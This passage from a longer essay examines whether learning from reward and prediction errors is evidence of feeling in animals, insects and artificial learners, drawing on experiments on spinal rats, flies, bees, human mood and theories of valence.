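*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) collects examples of learning by subjects that probably feel nothing. Rats with a severed spinal cord can learn to hold up a hind leg to avoid shocks to the foot, although the leg has no connection to the brain. Cats without a forebrain or midbrain learned that one tone meant shock and another did not, and slowly learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. Sleeping people can learn to associate a cue with an outcome. Mason and Lavery conclude that such simple learning is a poor sign of feeling in fish, and the same reasoning applies to flies.

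Experiments on awake people who are unaware of a cue are more controversial. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, examined 41 studies and found methodological flaws in most of them. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, flashed symbols between visual masks and let people gamble on whether each one would win or lose them a token. When people consciously saw the symbol, their hearts slowed more after a loss than after a win. When they did not, their hearts responded the same way to both, which suggests they had not learned what the symbols meant.

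These disputes matter less to the question about feeling than they might seem to, because an experiment that hides the cue does not hide the outcome. A person who never works out which picture predicts a shock still feels the shock. The low-dose cocaine study is more relevant because the users did not notice the reinforcer itself.

More complicated learning might be a better sign. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* notes that when there is a gap in time between a cue and an outcome, awake volunteers seem to need to consciously understand the link to learn it. Flies can learn across such a gap, but so can sleeping people and guinea pigs without a forebrain. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a stricter sign, which includes learning about new combinations of features and using one learned cue to teach another. According to *In Search of the Origins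 of Consciousness*, a review of their book, no experiment has convincingly shown people learning in all these ways from stimuli they did not consciously perceive. But a program that learns from temporal-difference errors can use one cue to teach another, as Pavlov's dog did with the metronome and the black square, so a machine can pass at least that part of the test.

### Does feeling do anything?

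If a severed spinal cord can learn to avoid shocks, it is unclear what pain adds. William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that pleasure and pain must affect behaviour. He observed that harmful things such as burns usually hurt, and useful things such as eating when hungry usually feel good. If pleasure and pain had no effect on behaviour, natural selection could not have matched them to benefit and harm, and burns might just as easily have felt delightful. James knew of exceptions, such as the pleasure of drunkenness, but thought they involved experiences that were not vital or not universal.

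*Epiphenomenalists* believe that brain processes cause feelings but feelings cause nothing. Frank Jackson defended this view in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982) by comparing feelings to the weight of a polar bear's coat. Selection favoured a warm coat, and warm coats are heavy. Similarly, selection might have favoured the brain process that protects a burnt hand, with pain as a by-product.

This explains why a useless feeling might exist, but not why it is unpleasant. A thick coat is bound to be heavy, but the epiphenomenalist has no comparable reason why avoiding harm should come with agony rather than delight. The link could be a basic law of nature, but then it is remarkable luck that the law pairs the right feelings with the right processes. Philosophers who think pain is itself a kind of brain process avoid this coincidence, but they still have to say which kind, and whether a prediction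 error is an example.

James's argument is fairly strong for people, who know that they feel, but it cannot show that flies feel. A fly that approached shocks would leave few offspring whether or not shocks hurt it, so selection would match its behaviour to harm and benefit either way. The argument does give us a reason to look for things that animals can do only if they feel. Mason and Lavery mention a possible lead from vision. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can reach for an object they don't consciously see, with their fingers the right distance apart, but they fail if they have to wait two seconds. Perhaps conscious feeling also helps animals use information about things that are no longer present, although nobody has shown this for pleasure or pain.

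### What might felt valence be?

If an animal does feel, its *felt valence* (how good or bad its experience is) could depend on the outcome itself, so that a shock hurts just as much when the animal expects it. It could instead depend on the reinforcement prediction error, so that sugar is pleasant only when it is better than expected. Or it could depend on how fast sensory prediction errors are shrinking or growing.

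#### Happiness and reward errors

Experiments suggest that reinforcement prediction errors play some role in human mood. For *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) scanned 26 people as they made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants rated their happiness on a slider. Their money grew from £20 to an average of £28.51, but their happiness did not rise with it.

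The best model of the ratings gave separate weights to certain rewards, to the average value of each gamble that a person chose and to the prediction error when the result appeared. The effect of each event faded by about 39% per trial, so that winning £1 five trials earlier had only 8% of the effect of winning it now. For a gamble, leaving out the fading, the model is

change in happiness = w × (expected reward) + v × (reward − expected reward)

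The weight v was larger than w, and this difference is the evidence that expectations matter. Suppose w is 3 and v is 6, and a person takes a gamble with an even chance of £0 or £2, so the expected reward is £1. Winning adds 3 + 6 = 9 points of happiness, and losing adds 3 − 6 = −3. If both weights were 6, winning would add 12 points and losing would add 0. The expectation would cancel out, and happiness would depend only on the money received.

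The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a shorter version on their phones. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found it again in four gambling experiments, including one with patients who had mood disorders. Among people without a diagnosis, those with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to the errors and those with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more, though both correlations were weak.

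In Blain and Rutledge's *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. Each car's prize varied at random and was shown in advance, but people had to learn which car was more likely to win. Their happiness followed the prediction error about the chance of winning more closely than the error about the prize. People learned about three times as fast when the better car kept changing, but their happiness didn't start to depend on a shorter stretch of past races. Mood and learning evidently use similar errors in different ways.

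The brain scans also suggest that a reward error contributes to a feeling but is not the feeling itself. In the study by Rutledge and colleagues, activity in the lower part of the striatum during the gambles predicted the next happiness rating. But just before people gave the rating, their happiness was related to activity in part of the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, and not to activity in that part of the striatum. The happiness slider measures mood, so it may reveal little about the pleasure of a single mouthful of sugar.

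#### Feeling as progress

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. If an animal's free energy drops from 5 to 2 in a second, its valence is +3, and if it climbs back to 5 in the next second, its valence is −3. They identify hope with a fall that is speeding up and happiness with one that is slowing down. In their model, negative valence is a sign that the world has changed, so the animal learns faster from new information.

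Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, makes a similar proposal about sensory prediction errors, and adds that animals learn to expect a certain rate of progress in reducing them. Progress feels good when it is faster than usual. People walking down a street cancel small errors all the time without much joy, because they are used to doing so.

The proposals disagree about some ordinary situations:

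| Situation | Valence follows the outcome | Valence follows the reinforcement prediction error | Valence follows the change in sensory prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock the animal fully expects | Bad | Neutral | Bad at first, because the body never treats injury as normal |
| Pain that stays the same for hours | Bad | Neutral | Neutral |
| An unexpected treat | Good | Good | Briefly bad, then good |

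The middle row is a serious problem for both error-based theories, because constant pain hurts. Van de Cruys could answer that a person in pain expects it to ease, so a lack of progress is disappointing. But then the pain would stop hurting once the person gave up hope of relief. The unexpected treat is awkward too, though Van de Cruys cites some evidence that people and monkeys first react badly even to pleasant surprises. Outcomes, errors and progress may all affect how people feel, and none of the theories has yet explained felt valence by itself.

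### Why errors cannot tell good lives from bad ones

Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike proposed in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) that the happiness of a learning program is its temporal-difference error. This is the theory in the middle column of the table, applied to machines. It has a consequence that follows from the algebra of the error,

d = r + gV(next) − V(now)

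Suppose that the task never ends and that every reward increases by the same amount c. The learner then receives an extra c now, gc for the next moment, g²c for the one after, and so on. Every prediction V therefore rises by

c + gc + g²c + … = c/(1 − g)

With the new rewards and predictions, the error is

(r + c) + g[V(next) + c/(1 − g)] − [V(now) + c/(1 − g)]

The terms containing c add up to c − (1 − g) × c/(1 − g), which is zero, so the error is still d.

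The hungry fly has learned that a smell brings sugar worth 1, with g = 0.9. Suppose a second fly's rewards are all lower by 2, so that sugar is worth −1 and an ordinary moment −2. Its predictions are then all lower by 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20.

| Event | Error in the first fly | Error in the second fly |
|---|---|---|
| The smell appears | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | −2 + 0.9 × (−19) + 20 = 0.9 |
| The expected sugar arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 0.9 × (−20) + 19 = 0 |
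| The sugar does not come | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 + 0.9 × (−20) + 19 = −1 |

The first fly's life is neutral with occasional treats, and the second's is bad throughout. Yet the two flies learn in the same way and make the same choices, and we could not tell them apart from a recording of their errors. If valence follows the outcome, then we cannot tell from the errors whether a life is pleasant or miserable. If valence is the error, the two flies feel the same. Any animal that has learned to predict its life accurately would feel the same as they do, because its errors average out to zero, so a life of torture would be no worse than a life of feasting if the animal predicted both accurately.

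This result holds only if the task is endless. If a learner's choices can end the task, adding a constant c to every reward can change its behaviour, because negative rewards give it a reason to stop early and positive rewards give it a reason to continue. So the best behavioural evidence of whether a situation is good or bad for a learner may be whether it would give something up to leave. Adding the constant partway through the learner's life also shifts its prediction errors by c at first, until its predictions adjust.

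### Do flies and other insects feel?

Flies can pursue a learned reward in a way that looks like craving. In *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences* (2023), Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues trained hungry flies by pairing a smell with red light that activated about 130 reward dopamine neurons and some other cells. The flies then chose between two smells in a T-shaped maze, where the arm with the trained smell gave 90-volt shocks. Flies trained with sugar increasingly avoided the shocks as the test went on. About half of the flies trained with light entered the electrified arm, whether the test lasted 15 seconds or a minute. In a second test, about half still went towards the shocks.

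Jovanoski and colleagues attribute this behaviour to reward neurons opposing punishment neurons. The shocks may therefore have had less effect on these flies than on others, so the flies may not have enjoyed the reward so much that they put up with pain. The result is at least as consistent with wanting the reward as with liking it. In Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues' experiments, flies even avoided the light that activated their reward neurons but later approached a smell paired with it. To test for liking, researchers would need a measure in flies comparable to lip-licking in rats, and evidence that it reflects pleasure.

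Some of the best evidence for feeling in insects comes from bees. Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka reported in *Unexpected rewards induce dopamine-dependent positive emotion-like state changes in bumblebees* (2016) that bees flew faster to a cue halfway between a rewarded one and an unrewarded one if they had just drunk a drop of sugar solution. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors removed the effect. The faster flight looks like optimism, though the sugar may simply have led the bees to predict that they would find more.

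In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bees choose between heated and unheated feeders. The bees avoided the heated feeders when all the feeders held equally strong sugar solution, but used them more often when the unheated ones held weaker solution. They used learned colours to choose, so the trade-off took place in the brain and was not just a reflex in the leg. In a review published the same year, *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons and colleagues found that adult flies met six of their eight criteria for pain, which include having sensors for injury and being able to weigh injury against reward.

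Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016) that the midbrain is enough for basic experience in vertebrates, because it combines information about the animal's body, needs and surroundings. They also argued that the insect central complex and nearby structures do the same job. If they are right, dopamine neurons that send fibres to the central complex, such as the PPM3 group, may be more relevant to feeling than those that send fibres to the mushroom body.

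The main sceptical reply is that all these responses could occur without feeling. Mason and Lavery support this reply by noting that rats that have lost their forebrain but kept much of the midbrain still lick a wound and attack its source. However, they assume that mammals need a forebrain to feel, and so that these rats feel nothing. Barron and Klein would reject that assumption, and without it the rats' behaviour is not evidence that learning and self-protection can happen without feeling.

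Shelley Adamo adds in *Is it pain if it does not hurt?* (2019) that selection keeps insect brains small and efficient, so circuits that produce feeling would have to be useful enough to justify the resources they use. But nobody knows how many resources feeling requires, or whether it needs its own circuits. Insects sometimes behave as if injuries don't hurt, for instance by walking normally on a crushed foot, but a fly with an injured leg can remain unusually sensitive to heat for weeks. The bees' trade-offs are a reason to take insect feeling seriously, but a prediction-error signal adds little evidence.

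### Artificial learners

Whether machines can suffer has become a practical dispute. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* in Business Standard reports that Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models in October 2026, though the company says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, says AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, and thinks teaching models that their welfare matters would make them very hard to control.

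The tests that give some evidence of feeling in insects are far less informative about programs. A program that values a smell at 2 and a shock at −1 will go through the shock to reach the smell, and one that adds up values for sugar and heat will trade them off as a bumblebee does. This behaviour shows only that somebody wrote or trained the program to compare numbers. It is better evidence of feeling in a bee, because bees share ancestors and many neural mechanisms with animals that certainly feel.

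Brian Tomasik nonetheless argued in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) that even simple artificial learners deserve a very small amount of moral weight, because feeling probably comes in degrees and these learners share an important mechanism with animal brains. On this view, the two-line program might count for almost nothing, but a vast number of more complicated learners could matter a great deal. The argument is most convincing to people who think that feeling consists of certain kinds of information processing and has no sharp lower limit. Someone who thinks that feeling needs a particular organisation can agree that learning from reward is one ingredient and still give these programs no moral weight.

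Even if artificial learners matter, we can't tell from their training rewards whether they are doing well or badly. The language model that was right once in four attempts had advantages of 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. If developers scored a right answer 0 and a wrong one −1, instead of 1 and 0, the average score would also drop by 1, so the advantages would be the same. The model would therefore end up with identical weights whether its trainers used only rewards or only punishments. The score usually arrives only after the answer is complete, so any feeling during the writing would have to come from the model's own activity, such as the good-bad direction that Han, Chalmers and Izmailov found. Nobody has shown that such activity comes with experience.

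*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists 14 properties that scientific theories associate with consciousness. It looks for them in the design of AI systems rather than in their behaviour, because a system trained on human writing can imitate the way conscious people talk. Two of the properties, using predictive coding to process input and learning from feedback to pursue goals, are closely related to prediction error. A system with only these two would lack most of the list. Butlin and colleagues judged none of the systems they examined to be a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system with the listed properties. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and it addresses whether a system has any experience, not whether that experience is good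 or bad.

In *We Are Beast Machines* (2021), an essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness, which he argues has more to do with being alive than with being intelligent. In his view, brains exist mainly to keep quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and oxygen within the limits that life requires. Emotions are the brain's predictions about how well it is controlling these quantities, and they feel good or bad because they concern the body's prospects. A language model has no living body, so on this account its prediction errors would not be feelings, even if they closely resembled dopamine signals.

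Seth's account also suggests a way to set the zero point between good and bad, which prediction errors leave undetermined. Adding a constant to every reward in an endless task doesn't change which actions are best, but adding ten degrees to a fly's body temperature could kill it. The limits an animal can survive separate better states from worse ones, whatever numbers its neurons use. But bacteria and plants also keep themselves within limits, and few people believe that they feel. Having a body to keep alive may be necessary for feeling, but it can hardly be sufficient. A robot that managed its own battery and repairs would raise the same question.
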